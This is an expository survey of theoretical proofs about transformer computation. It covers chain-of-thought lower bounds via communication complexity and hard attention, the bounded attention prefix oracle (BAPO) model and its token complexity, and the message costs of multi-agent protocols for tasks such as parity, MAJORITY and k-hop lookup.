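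Earlier proofs that CoT helps relied on a conjecture, for instance that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside TC0. This proof needs no such conjecture, but like the multi-layer theorem, it requires enormous prompt lengths. L + 1 layers can also solve the task, so the proof doesn't show that a chain of thought can do something that depth cannot. One layer that writes L tokens and then an answer makes L + 1 passes, so each written token replaces one layer. In practice, a designer fixes the number of layers in advance, whereas a model can write more tokens when a question needs them.

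### One step per hop

In the second theorem of Peng and colleagues, the prompt lists a function f, and the layer must apply it K times, starting from a given element. They prove that this can take on the order of $\sqrt{n/Hdp}$ CoT steps.

The proof uses pointer chasing. Alice has a function $f_A$ on n elements and Bob has a function $f_B$. They combine the two into one function on 2n elements, in which Alice's entries point into Bob's half of the list and Bob's entries point into hers:

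$$f(i) = f_A(i) + n \ \text{ for } i \le n, \qquad f(i) = f_B(i-n) \ \text{ for } i > n$$

Applying f repeatedly then means consulting Alice and Bob in turn.

Suppose that a layer can follow the chain in R steps. Alice and Bob run it together. At each step, both know every token that the layer has written so far, so each can compute the partial sums over their own half of the list. Alice sends hers, which takes H(d+1)p bits, and Bob replies with his. (The printed formula for Alice's weighted sum leaves out the exponential.) Both then add the terms for the written tokens and compute the next token. Each CoT step takes two rounds and 2H(d+1)p bits, so all R steps take 2R rounds and 2RH(d+1)p bits.

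From earlier work on pointer chasing, Peng and colleagues take the fact that 2c rounds are too few to follow 2c + 1 lookups cheaply. A protocol that tries needs at least

$$\frac{n}{2000c} - 2c\log n$$

bits, even if it may be wrong on a third of random functions. A layer that finished in c steps would get by with 2cH(d+1)p bits, and this is too few whenever c is no more than $\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{n/Hdp}$. So the layer must take more steps than that.

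They set the number of hops, K, to this value, so the bound comes to about one step per hop. However, the printed proof counts a lookup in $f_A$ and one in $f_B$ as a single hop, although together they apply f twice. With that corrected, the proof gives one step for every two hops. The theorem only rules out large savings over the obvious method of writing down the result of every lookup, though Peng and colleagues present it as a warning that CoT needs "far more tokens" for long chains.

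The bound is also small unless the input is far longer than those used in practice. For the layer with 12 heads, Hdp is 12,288. A bound of ten steps requires $\sqrt{n/Hdp}$ to be 1,000, so n has to be about 12 billion. Listing a function of that size would take roughly 80 billion tokens.

A better proof is available for a layer that must always be right. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) studies hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score, but its way of ordering the messages also works for softmax. Alice and Bob alternate who speaks first in each step. If Bob speaks first in one step, Alice replies and then opens the next step, so her two messages count as one round. R steps therefore take R + 1 rounds instead of 2R, and either person may start.

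A layer that followed K hops with only K − 1 passes, counting the pass that produces the answer, would thus give a protocol with K rounds in which the wrong person speaks first. By Viola's lower bound, an error-free protocol of this kind needs at least n/8 bits. The layer therefore needs all K passes as long as 2(K − 1)H(d+1)p is less than n/8. This restores the requirement of one step per hop for chains of up to order n/Hdp hops, whereas the original theorem only reaches the square root of that length. For ten hops and the layer with 12 heads, the argument requires Alice and Bob each to have a function on 1.8 million elements. The original theorem requires a much larger number because it also covers layers that err on up to a third of random functions.

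Both versions concern a single layer. A model with more layers may need far fewer tokens than hops, because the doubling trick lets a six-layer decoder follow sixteen hops in one pass if they all lead backwards.

### Paying only for a yes

Barceló and colleagues prove that a single hard-attention layer needs exactly t passes to apply a function t times, for any fixed number of heads and all large enough n. The proof needs no limit on d or p because a hard head returns the vector of one token, and Alice and Bob can identify that token in about 2 log n bits, however long the vector is. With 12 heads and ten hops, Viola's bound implies that the result holds once the list reaches about 118,000 entries.

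They also characterise what a layer with one hard head can compute in any given number of passes. Suppose a player tries to find the value of a function on a hidden input by asking questions such as "Is the third symbol a 7?", and only the yes answers are counted. The rank of the function, which Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced in machine learning theory, is the smallest number of yes answers that is enough for every input.

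Each pass of a hard-attention head corresponds to getting one yes in this game. The query scores every possible combination of position and symbol, and the head returns the highest-scoring combination that occurs in the input. The player would learn the same thing by asking about the combinations in order of score until she gets a yes. The rank is therefore the smallest number of passes. To find f(f(1)), she asks whether f(1) is 1, 2, 3 and so on until she gets a yes, then finds f of that value the same way. Barceló and colleagues show that applying f t times requires t yeses when n is greater than 2t.

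Communication complexity doesn't help with a second example, finding the position of the k-th 1 in a string of N bits. One hard head needs k passes when N is at least k² + k, and any fixed number of heads still needs k passes once N is large enough. But Alice and Bob can solve this problem with little communication, since each can send the positions of their own first k 1s in about k log N bits. Barceló and colleagues therefore had to argue directly about which bits the heads can read.

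### Tasks whose chains must grow with the input

The hard-attention bounds so far are for one layer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that four tasks need long chains in the worst case for transformers with any fixed number of layers and heads. The proof allows vectors of any length and precision, an unlimited vocabulary for the chain of thought, and a different network for every input length. In the table, |V| and |E| are the numbers of vertices and edges in the graph.

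| Task | Steps needed, up to a constant | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Whether N bits contain an even number of 1s (parity) | N | The parity of the first bit, the first two, the first three and so on |
| The middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | One of order N log N for the whole product, based on the Fourier transform |
| The median of N numbers | N | The smaller half of the numbers in ascending order |
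| Whether a path links two vertices of a directed graph without cycles | \|E\| log \|V\| | Breadth-first search, of the same order |

Amiri and colleagues prove the first result with random restrictions, a technique from the study of Boolean circuits that Michael Hahn applied to transformers in 2020. They fix part of the input so that every attention head looks only at the fixed part. An argument that counts communicated bits could not prove this result, because Bob can compute parity from his own input and a single bit from Alice.

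A hard head reads only one position, but which position it reads depends on the whole input. This lets a single head decide whether all N bits are 1, even though every bit can matter, by attending to a 0 if there is one. A proof of a linear bound for parity therefore has to show that a head can't use this dependence to get around the bound, and not just that every bit matters.

The proof has two stages. First, a lemma based on Hahn's work shows that fixing a small fraction of the input symbols can make every vector the network computes for the input, in every layer, depend on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c depends on the layers, the heads and the alphabet, but not on N.

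The second stage goes through the chain of thought one token at a time. For each head, it finds the position in the input that could achieve the highest attention score. It then fixes the symbols that this position depends on, at most c of them, to values that achieve that score. The head then attends to this position whatever the other symbols are, so its output is fixed. With L layers of H heads, fixing one written token requires fixing at most cHL symbols. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this process fixes the whole chain, including the answer, while many input bits are still free. This is a contradiction for parity, because flipping any free bit changes the right answer.

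For the graph task, Amiri and colleagues translate parity into a graph with an "even" and an "odd" vertex at each level. A 0 in the input joins even to even and odd to odd, and a 1 joins even to odd and odd to even. A path leads from the first even vertex to the last even vertex exactly when the number of 1s is even. If the edges appear in order, a chain of thought can follow the path with one token per level. The construction therefore seems to support a bound of order |E|, without the factor log |V|.

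Like the multi-layer theorem of Chen and colleagues, this proof needs extremely long inputs. In the lemma, each layer multiplies c by at least $2^cH + 1$ when the input consists of bits. Starting from c = 1, two layers of 12 heads raise c to about 10 billion, and fixing one written token can then use up 240 billion input bits. For a shorter input, the proof doesn't guarantee a single step. With a third layer, c has about three billion digits. The true requirement may still be close to one step per bit, but the proof doesn't establish this at any usable length.

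### Why the linear bounds do not carry over to softmax

Unlike a hard-attention head, a softmax head can attend equally to all N bits and output the fraction of 1s. This needs only about log N bits of precision, and an unlimited per-token network can then compute the parity from the fraction. Parity therefore takes no CoT steps in the model used in the one-layer proofs.

Amiri and colleagues acknowledge that some softmax transformers can represent parity, but they chose four tasks on which they expect trained transformers to struggle anyway. In each task, flipping any one of a large share of the input bits changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that a transformer can compute such sensitive functions of long inputs only with weights so finely tuned that small changes ruin the result, and training rarely finds such weights. On this view, hard attention is a better guide to what models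 learn than softmax with ideal weights. That is a reasonable argument for using the hard-attention model, but it turns a claim about what weights can represent into a claim about what training finds, which the linear bounds don't prove.

The method gives two further results for hard attention. One is that any pattern a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise needs either no chain of thought or one whose length grows in proportion to the input. For example, recognising brackets nested at most two deep needs no chain of thought, while parity needs one that grows with the input.

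The other result concerns a model that writes only filler dots before its answer. The dots give it more positions to compute at but no record of intermediate results. To compute parity this way, the model needs a number of dots that grows faster than any fixed power of N. A chain of $2^N + 2$ tokens is enough, because the model can use each of $2^N$ dots to check whether the input equals one particular string, and a last dot to read off the stored answer for the string that matched. Useful chains for parity therefore depend on what the tokens contain, not only on the extra passes.

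### From a few steps to polynomial time

Amiri and colleagues explain why it would be very hard to prove by similar methods that some task needs a chain of order N². A chain of thought can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with about one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's tape position, latest action and current state. To find the symbol at the current position, one attention head looks up the latest token that records a write there, and another reads the original input in case there is none. A task that needed N² tokens would therefore also need about N² machine steps. Complexity theorists have struggled to prove such bounds, even for NP-complete problems.

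According to Barceló and colleagues, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that softmax decoders with a fixed number of layers, using the same weights for all input lengths, can solve every polynomial-time problem if they may write polynomially many chain-of-thought tokens. They can't solve any other problems with that many tokens, because an ordinary computer could run the transformer in polynomial time. Li, Liu and others showed that if the weights may vary with input length, the decoders can solve every problem that has circuits of polynomial size.

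Very short chains add much less. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that a TC0 circuit whose size is $|\Sigma|^T$ times a power of N can simulate a transformer that writes T tokens from a vocabulary Σ. One can picture the circuit as trying all possible chains in parallel and keeping the one that the transformer would have written. For a constant T, the size remains polynomial, so a constant number of steps doesn't take transformers out of TC0. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, as complexity theorists believe, some tasks can't be solved in any constant number of steps, including one that the paper calls TwoChain.

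The same count works for $O(\log N)$ steps if the vocabulary is fixed. With 50,000 tokens and $\log_2 N$ steps, the factor is about $N^{15.6}$, which is huge but still polynomial. The count fails if the vocabulary has a separate token for each of $n$ elements, as in the proofs about function composition, because $n^{\log n}$ grows faster than any polynomial.

This is compatible with the corollary of Chen and colleagues, in which a constant number of steps exponentially reduces the width needed. A decoder with one more layer can solve their task, so the task is in TC0. On such a task, a few steps can greatly reduce the width or depth needed, while problems outside TC0 need a chain whose length grows with the input.

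The 2026 results for softmax attention with several layers differ in kind from the bounds for hard attention. The TwoChain limit is conditional, and *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction. The construction takes certain hard-attention transformers that write a chain of thought and multiplies their attention scores by a factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the permitted length. The resulting softmax transformers write exactly the same tokens. Chains that work with hard attention can therefore work with softmax too, but this doesn't show whether shorter chains would be enough for softmax. Amiri and colleagues left that question open in 2025, with the added condition that a transformer must be able to learn the shorter chain in practice.

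## Proofs in an abstract model of limited bandwidth

The proofs so far start from a transformer with a stated number of layers and heads, and those for deeper models apply only to prompts too long to occur in practice. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) leave out almost all of the architecture. They ask how much information about the early part of an input has to reach the later part, and they conjecture that large language models can pass on only a small, fixed amount accurately. They model this limit with the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO.

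### Two channels across a cut

Cut the input anywhere into a prefix and a suffix. A function called the suffix oracle has to give the answer. It has the whole suffix, and it receives two things from the prefix:

- a summary of a bits, which depends only on the prefix
- up to b tokens of the prefix, together with their positions.

An attention function selects the tokens by evaluating each prefix token separately, given the whole suffix. If it selects more than b tokens, an adversary chooses which b to keep. A BAPO solves a problem if it gives the right answer for every input, every cut and every choice by the adversary. A problem is BAPO-easy if some constant a and b are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. In terms of Alice and Bob, Alice holds the prefix and sends one message to Bob, who holds the suffix and may also look up a few of her tokens.

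Some assumptions make a BAPO stronger than a transformer. Its functions can compute anything, with no limit on time or depth. The attention function takes the whole suffix as input, whereas a real head computes its query from one position, which contains information about other positions only if earlier layers have gathered it. A BAPO also has access to every token's exact position, while real models often fail to track positions accurately.

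Other assumptions make the model weaker than a real transformer. Its attention returns raw tokens, whereas a real head can read vectors that lower layers have processed. It can't average over the prefix as a softmax head does. It selects all its tokens at once, so one lookup can't depend on the result of another. It also has to work at every cut, which partly offsets the advantage of unlimited computing power.

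A BAPO is stronger than a transformer in some ways and weaker in others, so its limits don't automatically apply to transformers, as those of the protocols in earlier sections do. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, state that no formal result connects the two. The claim that real models have a small constant bandwidth is therefore a hypothesis. The architecture doesn't impose this limit, since even a single layer can be 65,536 bits wide. Schnabel and colleagues call the supposed limit the "effective bandwidth" of a trained model. They infer it from tests on large language models and say they don't know its cause.

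### One lookup and one count

In INDEX, the input is a list followed by the position of the entry to report. Alice had to send her whole list, but a BAPO needs no summary and only one attended token. The position comes last, so it is always in the suffix, and the attention function selects only the prefix token at that position. If the entry comes after the cut, the suffix oracle already receives it.

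MAJORITY is the problem of deciding whether a string of N bits has more 1s than 0s. The summary can be the number of 1s in the prefix, which takes log N bits, rounded up. For N = 101 this is seven bits, although six are enough, because after a late cut many counts already settle the answer, which leaves at most 52 cases to distinguish. Attended tokens hardly help, because each reveals only one bit of the string. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the summary must grow in proportion to log N even if b grows almost as fast as N, for example as $N^{0.99}$.

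MAJORITY is therefore hard only in the sense that no constant bandwidth is enough for every input length. Twenty bits of bandwidth are enough for two million tokens. If a model fails on a 101-bit input because of its bandwidth, that bandwidth must be less than six bits.

The table gives the main results. In Match2 and Match3, the model only has to decide whether the last number belongs to a matching pair or triple. In reachability, the input lists the edges E of a directed graph, followed by two nodes, and the model must decide whether a path leads from one to the other.

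| Problem | Bandwidth that is enough | Order of summary bits needed if b is constant |
|---|---|---|
| INDEX | 1 token | Constant |
| Match2 | 1 token | Constant |
| Equality of two strings | 1 bit and 1 token | Constant |
| Set disjointness | 1 bit and 1 token | Constant |
| Regular languages (patterns that a machine with q states can recognise) | log q bits, rounded up | Constant for each language |
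| MAJORITY | log N bits, rounded up | log N |
| Match3 | The whole input | N |
| Reachability | The whole input | At least $\lvert E\rvert^{1/3} \log \lvert E\rvert$ |

Equality and disjointness are easy because a single counterexample settles them. To compare two strings, the attention function returns yes for any prefix token that differs from its counterpart in the suffix. If the cut falls inside the second string, some counterparts are also in the prefix, and the summary bit indicates whether any of those differ. So the standard hard problem of communication complexity is easy here, as it was for the small two-layer transformers of Bhattamishra and colleagues. Match3 is different because the attention function evaluates each token separately and can't detect a pair.

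For regular languages, the summary is the state that the machine has reached at the cut. Any bandwidth excludes infinitely many of these languages, since the number of states has no upper limit. For some other tasks, the difficulty grows with the size of the vocabulary, not the length of the input. If b is constant, finding a token that occurs exactly once takes a summary of about as many bits as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

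### Masking tokens and the pigeonhole principle

All the hardness proofs first make attention useless and then show that there are more prefixes than possible summaries. Suppose a BAPO with a bits and b tokens solves MAJORITY. Take $2^a + 1$ prefixes of equal length, each with a different number of 1s, and the same number of suffixes. For each suffix, find positions where the attention function would select a 0 or would select a 1, and put that symbol there in all the prefixes. Stop after b such positions, or when none remain. These symbols are the masking tokens. Whatever the suffix, the adversary can now pass on only masking tokens, which are the same in all the prefixes.

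There are only $2^a$ possible summaries, so two of the prefixes share a summary. Some suffix produces a majority of 1s when appended to the prefix with more 1s, but not when appended to the other. The suffix oracle receives the same information in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

The masking tokens take up space, b of them for each suffix. The construction of Schnabel and colleagues produces a failure at

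$$N = 2(b+1)(2^a+1)$$

With ten bits and ten attended tokens, this is 22,550. Ten bits alone are enough for up to just over 2,000 tokens, so the true threshold is between these two numbers.

For Match3, the proof uses about N/8b possible last numbers, each with a pair that matches it and no other. A prefix may contain or omit each pair independently, so the summary needs one bit per pair. For reachability, the prefix describes several paths that run side by side. Rearranging the edges between two neighbouring layers of nodes changes which starting node leads to which end, so the summary must record the arrangement.

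Schnabel and colleagues also tried stronger versions of the model. In one, the attention function scores each token and selects the b highest. In another, it selects tokens several times in succession. With both changes and access to the suffix tokens, a BAPO can follow k hops of repeated induction heads in 2k selections. The basic version seems unable to do even one hop, because the adversary can return an old occurrence of a token instead of the latest. MAJORITY, Match3 and reachability stay hard for any constant number of selections. For Match3, this fits Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's conjecture that deeper transformers can't do it efficiently either, though the result is evidence only about the model.

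### Constant bandwidth is enough with a chain of thought

When the model can write intermediate tokens, each one is the output of a new BAPO computation on the input and all earlier tokens. Schnabel and colleagues prove that two summary bits and three attended tokens are then enough to solve every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem that some computer program always answers correctly.

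The chain of thought simulates a Turing machine. After each machine step, it writes out the entire tape again, with a token for the machine's state just before the cell where the head is. Only the cells around the head change from one copy to the next. To write the next token, the suffix oracle needs three attended tokens: the token at the same place in the previous copy, the token to its left, and the previous state with its position.

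It also needs the symbol under the head. The attention function can't select this symbol, because doing so would first require the position of the state token. Instead, the summary includes the symbol that follows the last state token in the prefix. This takes two bits because there are four cases: the symbol is 0, it is 1, it lies just beyond the cut, or the prefix contains no state token.

A computation of 1,000 steps on a tape of 100 cells takes a chain of about 100,000 tokens. The hard-attention construction from the previous section needs only about 1,000, but it relies on finding the last write to a given cell, and the basic BAPO can't search for the latest occurrence of anything.

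### The price in tokens

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) define the token complexity of a problem as the fewest CoT tokens a constant-bandwidth BAPO needs to solve every instance of a given size. They use the version of the BAPO with attention scores. The chain's vocabulary may not grow faster than the input's, since otherwise a single token could hold any amount of information. They prove that MAJORITY and Match3 need on the order of N tokens, and that reachability needs on the order of |E|.

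The proof extends the masking to the whole chain. For every possible summary, suffix and CoT step, it adds masking tokens and then determines which token the BAPO would write next. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the input has room for all these masking tokens. Two inputs with opposite correct answers then produce the same chain and the same final answer.

The constant in this bound falls steeply as the bandwidth grows. For MAJORITY, the construction gives a lower bound of about one CoT token per $2^{2a+2}\,b$ input tokens. With no summary and two attended tokens, that is one per eight, so a string of 100 bits needs at least 12 CoT tokens. With a ten-bit summary and ten attended tokens, it is one per 42 million. The linear bounds therefore constrain a model little unless its effective bandwidth is tiny.

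Running time gives another bound on chain length. An ordinary computer can run a transformer in about N² steps per token, so a problem that takes much longer than that needs a long chain. This argument doesn't apply to BAPOs, because they can compute functions that no computer can. If the last token encodes a program, for instance, the suffix oracle can output whether that program halts on every input.

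### The input-doubling loophole

Unlimited computing power also creates what Tomlinson and colleagues call the input-doubling loophole. Suppose the input appears twice, with a divider between the copies. Wherever the cut falls, either the prefix contains the whole first copy or the suffix contains the whole second copy. Whichever side has a complete copy can solve the problem, and one summary bit is enough to pass on the answer.

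A BAPO with a chain of thought can therefore solve any yes-or-no problem, even an undecidable one, in N + 1 tokens by copying the input and then answering. This makes the Turing machine construction unnecessary in the basic model. It also means that no yes-or-no problem needs more than a linear chain in that model, so the model can't be used to distinguish counting from problems that no program can solve.

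The loophole exists because the prefix oracle, the function that computes the summary, represents part of the transformer but has none of the transformer's limits. Tomlinson and colleagues add a condition called self-consistency. A BAPO with the same bandwidth must be able to compute a prefix's summary wherever that prefix is cut in two, using the same summary function on the part before the cut. They call the restricted model cBAPO.

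With doubling, a prefix might contain the first copy of the input and a quarter of the second. The suffix lacks that quarter, so the summary has to contain the answer. Cutting this prefix in the middle of the first copy leaves the first half of the input before the cut, and the second half and first quarter after it. The later piece lacks the second quarter, so neither piece has the whole input, and computing the summary looks as hard as the original problem. Tomlinson and colleagues say that it "appears to be", so this part is an argument and not a full proof. The summary function has to be the same throughout because a third copy would otherwise reopen the loophole.

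A BAPO that uses no summary meets the condition automatically. The summary for a regular language also meets it, because the machine's state at one position and the tokens after it determine the state at a later position. Equality and disjointness seem to need a second round of attention. The lower bounds on token complexity still hold, because the condition only makes a BAPO weaker.

Under self-consistency, the length of a construction means something again:

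| Task | Tokens that the proof requires | Tokens that are enough for a cBAPO |
|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | Order N | Order N log N |
| Match3 | Order N | Order N |
| Reachability with \|V\| nodes | Order \|E\| | Order \|V\|² |
| Pointer chain of k lookups | No bound on chain length | k |

For MAJORITY, the chain contains the running count after each input bit, written with one binary digit per token. With a large vocabulary, a whole count fits into one token, which removes the factor of log N from the chain's length.

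For Match3, the chain goes through the list and writes, for each number, the number that would complete the triple, followed by 1 if that number is in the list or 0 if it isn't. If the list is 9, 2, 3, the last number is 7 and the modulus is 12, the chain is 8, 0, 3, 1, because the triple with 9 requires an 8, which isn't in the list, and the triple with 2 requires a 3, which is. Each lookup is an instance of Match2. For reachability, the chain carries out a graph search and writes the status of every node each time it visits one. Its length matches the lower bound only when the graph has on the order of |V|² edges, and Tomlinson and colleagues leave open whether sparse graphs need fewer tokens. They also don't know of any problem whose cBAPO chain must be longer than linear.

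The pointer chain is a BAPO-hard problem that can be solved with a short chain of thought. The input lists the values of a function f on n elements, and the task is to apply f k times, starting from element 1. If k grows with n, but more slowly than n, no constant-bandwidth BAPO can do this in a single step. With a chain of thought, the BAPO can write down each result and look up the value of f for it, which takes one attended token and no summary. The chain has k tokens regardless of n, so a problem with a million elements and k = 1,000 takes 1,000 tokens. Tomlinson and colleagues don't prove that a shorter chain would fail, whereas Barceló and colleagues proved this for one hard-attention layer.

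### MAJORITY and parity

According to Schnabel and colleagues, MAJORITY should be trivial for transformers based on threshold circuits, since a single threshold gate computes it. A softmax head can also compute it by averaging all the bits. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the disagreement to BAPO's hard attention, which can't express such an average. That explains why attending to extra tokens doesn't help, but the average also takes about log N bits of precision, the size of the BAPO's summary.

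MAJORITY therefore requires a fairly similar amount of information in each model, but the models have different thresholds for hardness. A requirement of log N counts as easy under Hsu's test, which excludes only growth as fast as a fixed power of N, but Schnabel and colleagues allow only a constant. Match3 and reachability are hard by both tests, so their hardness depends less on the choice of threshold. Experiments don't settle whether MAJORITY is hard either, since small transformers trained on it learn it, while language models that answer without a chain of thought do badly.

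Parity causes the opposite conflict. A BAPO needs only one summary bit, which indicates whether the prefix contains an even number of 1s. Amiri and colleagues proved that under hard attention, parity needs a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the input length. Both results hold because the prefix's parity is easy to send, but some part of the network has to compute it first, and the BAPO model does not count that computation.

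Parity is still BAPO-easy when self-consistency is required, because the parity of a prefix follows from the parity of a shorter prefix and the tokens in between. But if each summary is computed from the one a single token earlier, the computation takes N successive steps, and the BAPO model doesn't measure that number. A transformer has only as many successive steps as it has layers. "BAPO-easy" therefore means that bandwidth is not the obstacle. Parity has a different obstacle, and Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers trained on it failed to fit even their training examples.

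The table compares four of the models for a single pass, without a chain of thought.

| Model | MAJORITY | Parity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold circuits | Easy | Easy | Bandwidth between tokens |
| Hard attention | Hard | Hard | Averages over many tokens |
| Massively parallel computation | Easy | Easy | Limits on what each machine can compute |
| BAPO | Hard | Easy | Averages, depth and limits on computation |

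Classifying a task as "easy" because threshold circuits can solve it is also weak evidence because transformers can't necessarily simulate every such circuit. The classification means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out. The programming language C-RASP avoids this problem because each of its programs translates directly into a transformer. C-RASP can count, but its attention can't depend on content, so it can't express an efficient lookup.

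None of these models addresses whether training would find suitable weights. Of the seven theories that Altabaa and colleagues compare, only Hahn and Rofin's account of sensitivity does.

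## Proofs about several agents that each hold part of the input

The BAPO proofs split one model's input in two and bound how much information must cross the split. In many applications of language models, a program actually does split a long document into chunks and gives each chunk to a separate copy of the model. These copies, or agents, can share information only by writing messages to one another, as Alice and Bob do. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) work out how many steps and messages the agents need for three kinds of task.

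### The model and its three costs

The system divides an input of N tokens equally among w agents. All agents run the same hard-attention decoder, which has a fixed number of layers and heads as N grows but may use vectors of any length. At each time step, an agent either generates a token or receives one from another agent, and adds it to its context. It can send a token to one other agent or broadcast it to all. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer. The vocabulary may grow as a power of N, so a token can carry on the order of log N bits. A longer message counts as several tokens, which doesn't change the results.

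The model has three measures of cost:

- The size is the number of steps that all the agents take together, which stands for total work.
- The computation depth is the length of the longest chain of steps, which stands for elapsed time.
- The communication budget is the number of tokens that agents send, with a broadcast counted once.

No agent takes more steps than the depth, so the size is at most w times the depth. Therefore, w agents need at least 1/w of the time that one agent would take for the same work.

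### What a team can't save

Adding agents never reduces the size by more than a constant factor, because one agent with the whole input can imitate the team. For each step that a team member takes, the single agent writes that member's name and then the token that member would have written, attending only to that member's chunk and messages. Its transcript is therefore about twice as long as the team's total number of steps.

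However, size counts each step as one, however much the agent reads in it. An ordinary transformer computes on the order of N² attention scores to read N tokens, while 32 agents with N/32 tokens each compute N²/32 in total. The single agent also needs a context window that holds the whole input and the transcript. A team can therefore save computation, and handle inputs that are too long for one agent, without reducing size.

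The second general result is that if a team can solve a task with a constant number of messages, whatever N is and however many agents share the input, then one agent can solve it with a chain of thought of constant length. To prove this, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues give each agent a single token of the input. Each agent then has so little to process that one transformer can simulate all N of them at once, one at each position, in a few extra layers. The transformer marks the positions where an agent would send a message, then writes out the messages one by one as CoT tokens and computes how the recipients would react.

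The requirement that this hold for every number of agents is essential. Amiri and colleagues proved that a single hard-attention agent needs a chain of thought with length of order N to compute parity, but two agents can compute it with one message. The number of messages therefore has to increase with the number of agents.

### Looking up one item

In associative recall, the input is a list of N key-value pairs, and every agent also receives the key to look up. Each worker uses attention to search its own part of the list, and the one that finds the key sends the value to the manager. The depth and the number of messages stay constant as the number of workers, w, grows. The size is of order w because every worker has to search its part.

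These quantities are constant only if the other workers send nothing. In the detailed version of the proof, however, each of them sends a "not found" token. The manager would then receive w messages, one per step, and both quantities would grow with w.

They also depend on the workers having the question. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) applies INDEX to two agents. One has a table of K yes-or-no entries, and the other has the number of the entry to look up. For K = 64, the agent with the table must send 64 bits if it speaks first, but a total of 7 bits is enough if the other agent asks first. However, 64 bits fit into 16 hexadecimal digits, so the order hardly matters for a table of this size.

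### Merging results in pairs

State tracking is the task of finding the combined effect of a sequence of operations, such as repeated shuffles of five cups. The operations come from a fixed finite set, and any two in a row have the same effect as a single operation in the set. Parity is a simple case, in which a 0 changes nothing and a 1 switches between even and odd. A worker can summarise its chunk as one operation without knowing what came before, so the task is easy to divide.

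In the prefix-sum protocol, each worker first combines the operations in its chunk, which takes about N/w steps. Then every odd-numbered worker sends its result to its even-numbered neighbour, who combines the two. The remaining half of the workers repeat this merging until one has the answer. The merging takes log w rounds, so the depth is of order N/w + log w. The table gives the figures for the parity of 1,024 bits, counting each round of merging as one step.

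| Agents | Bits per agent | Depth | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 2 | 512 | 513 | 1 |
| 8 | 128 | 131 | 7 |
| 32 | 32 | 37 | 31 |
| 128 | 8 | 15 | 127 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 11 | 1,023 |

Thirty-two agents reduce the depth from 1,024 to about 37 with 31 messages, or 32 if the last worker reports to a separate manager. Going from 32 agents to 1,024 saves only another 26 steps and takes 33 times as many messages.

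Merging results in pairs also keeps the depth low. If all the workers reported directly to one manager, the manager could receive only one result per step. The depth would be at least 64 with 32 workers and at least 136 with 128 workers, compared with 15 for the pairwise method. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that many existing systems use a single manager in this way and only shift the bottleneck to it.

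For parity, the number of messages cannot be much lower, because every worker's chunk can change the answer and so nearly every worker has to send something. The lower bound on depth follows from the single-agent bound. A single agent needs a chain of order N, so a team's size must also be of order N, and its depth must be at least of order N/w. The proof of the single-agent bound works only for extremely long inputs, so the depth bound has the same limitation. The protocol achieves a depth of 37 on 1,024 bits, but nobody has proved that a team of 32 can't do better.

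Merging can also go wrong. Suppose each of M operations in the protocol independently gives the wrong parity with probability ε. Two errors cancel, so the final answer is wrong when the number of errors is odd, which has probability

$$\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^M}{2}$$

With 32 workers and 31 merges, M is 63, and an ε of 0.1% makes the answer wrong about 6% of the time. If 1,024 agents each start with a single bit, there are 1,023 merges and the error rate is 44%, close to the 50% of random guessing. Smaller chunks therefore help only if they make each operation more reliable, which may well happen with real models.

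### Questions that need several lookups

For k-hop reasoning, each worker holds part of a list of N facts, and all of them receive a question such as "Who is the doctor of the mayor of Anna's city?" In the iterative-query protocol, the manager broadcasts one lookup at a time. It asks for Anna's city, and the worker with that fact replies "Ghent". It then asks for the mayor of Ghent, and finally for the mayor's doctor. This takes about two messages per hop, so the depth and the number of messages are both of order k. The size is of order wk because all w workers search their lists in every round.

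More workers don't shorten the chain in the worst case, since each lookup depends on the previous result. A single agent with all the facts also needs only about k steps, possibly fewer if it can follow several hops in one pass through its layers. Splitting the facts allows a longer list, but takes on the order of k messages that a single agent wouldn't need. If one worker happens to have all the relevant facts, it can answer alone.

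The lower bound uses a result that Tesson and Thérien published in 2002. If two people hold alternate entries in a list of k permutations of five elements, they must exchange on the order of k bits to work out the combined effect, however often they take turns. Each permutation can serve as one function in a k-hop question, with two agents holding alternate functions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the team needs on the order of k messages. They claim a lower bound of only k/log(N + k) on the depth, because one message can carry log(N + k) bits.

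The same division should apply to the number of messages. A rearrangement of five elements takes only seven bits, so an agent could pack several into one token and send its half of the list using on the order of k/log(N + k) tokens. Pointer chasing seems to repair the proof if the question alternates between two functions on n elements, one held by each agent, so that N = 2n. The lower bound of Fischer and colleagues is of order k log(n/k) bits with unlimited rounds. If k is at most the square root of n, this is at least of order k log n, so at log(N + k) bits per message the agents need on the order of k messages. The depth bound then loses its logarithmic factor as well.

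### Why a vote can't replace the messages

A popular alternative is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. Each agent receives the whole input and works alone, and the most common answer becomes the output. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each hard-attention agent may write only on the order of log N tokens, computing parity without error by majority vote requires a number of agents exponential in some power of N, even if every agent has different weights. The prefix-sum protocol needs only N agents for the same depth.

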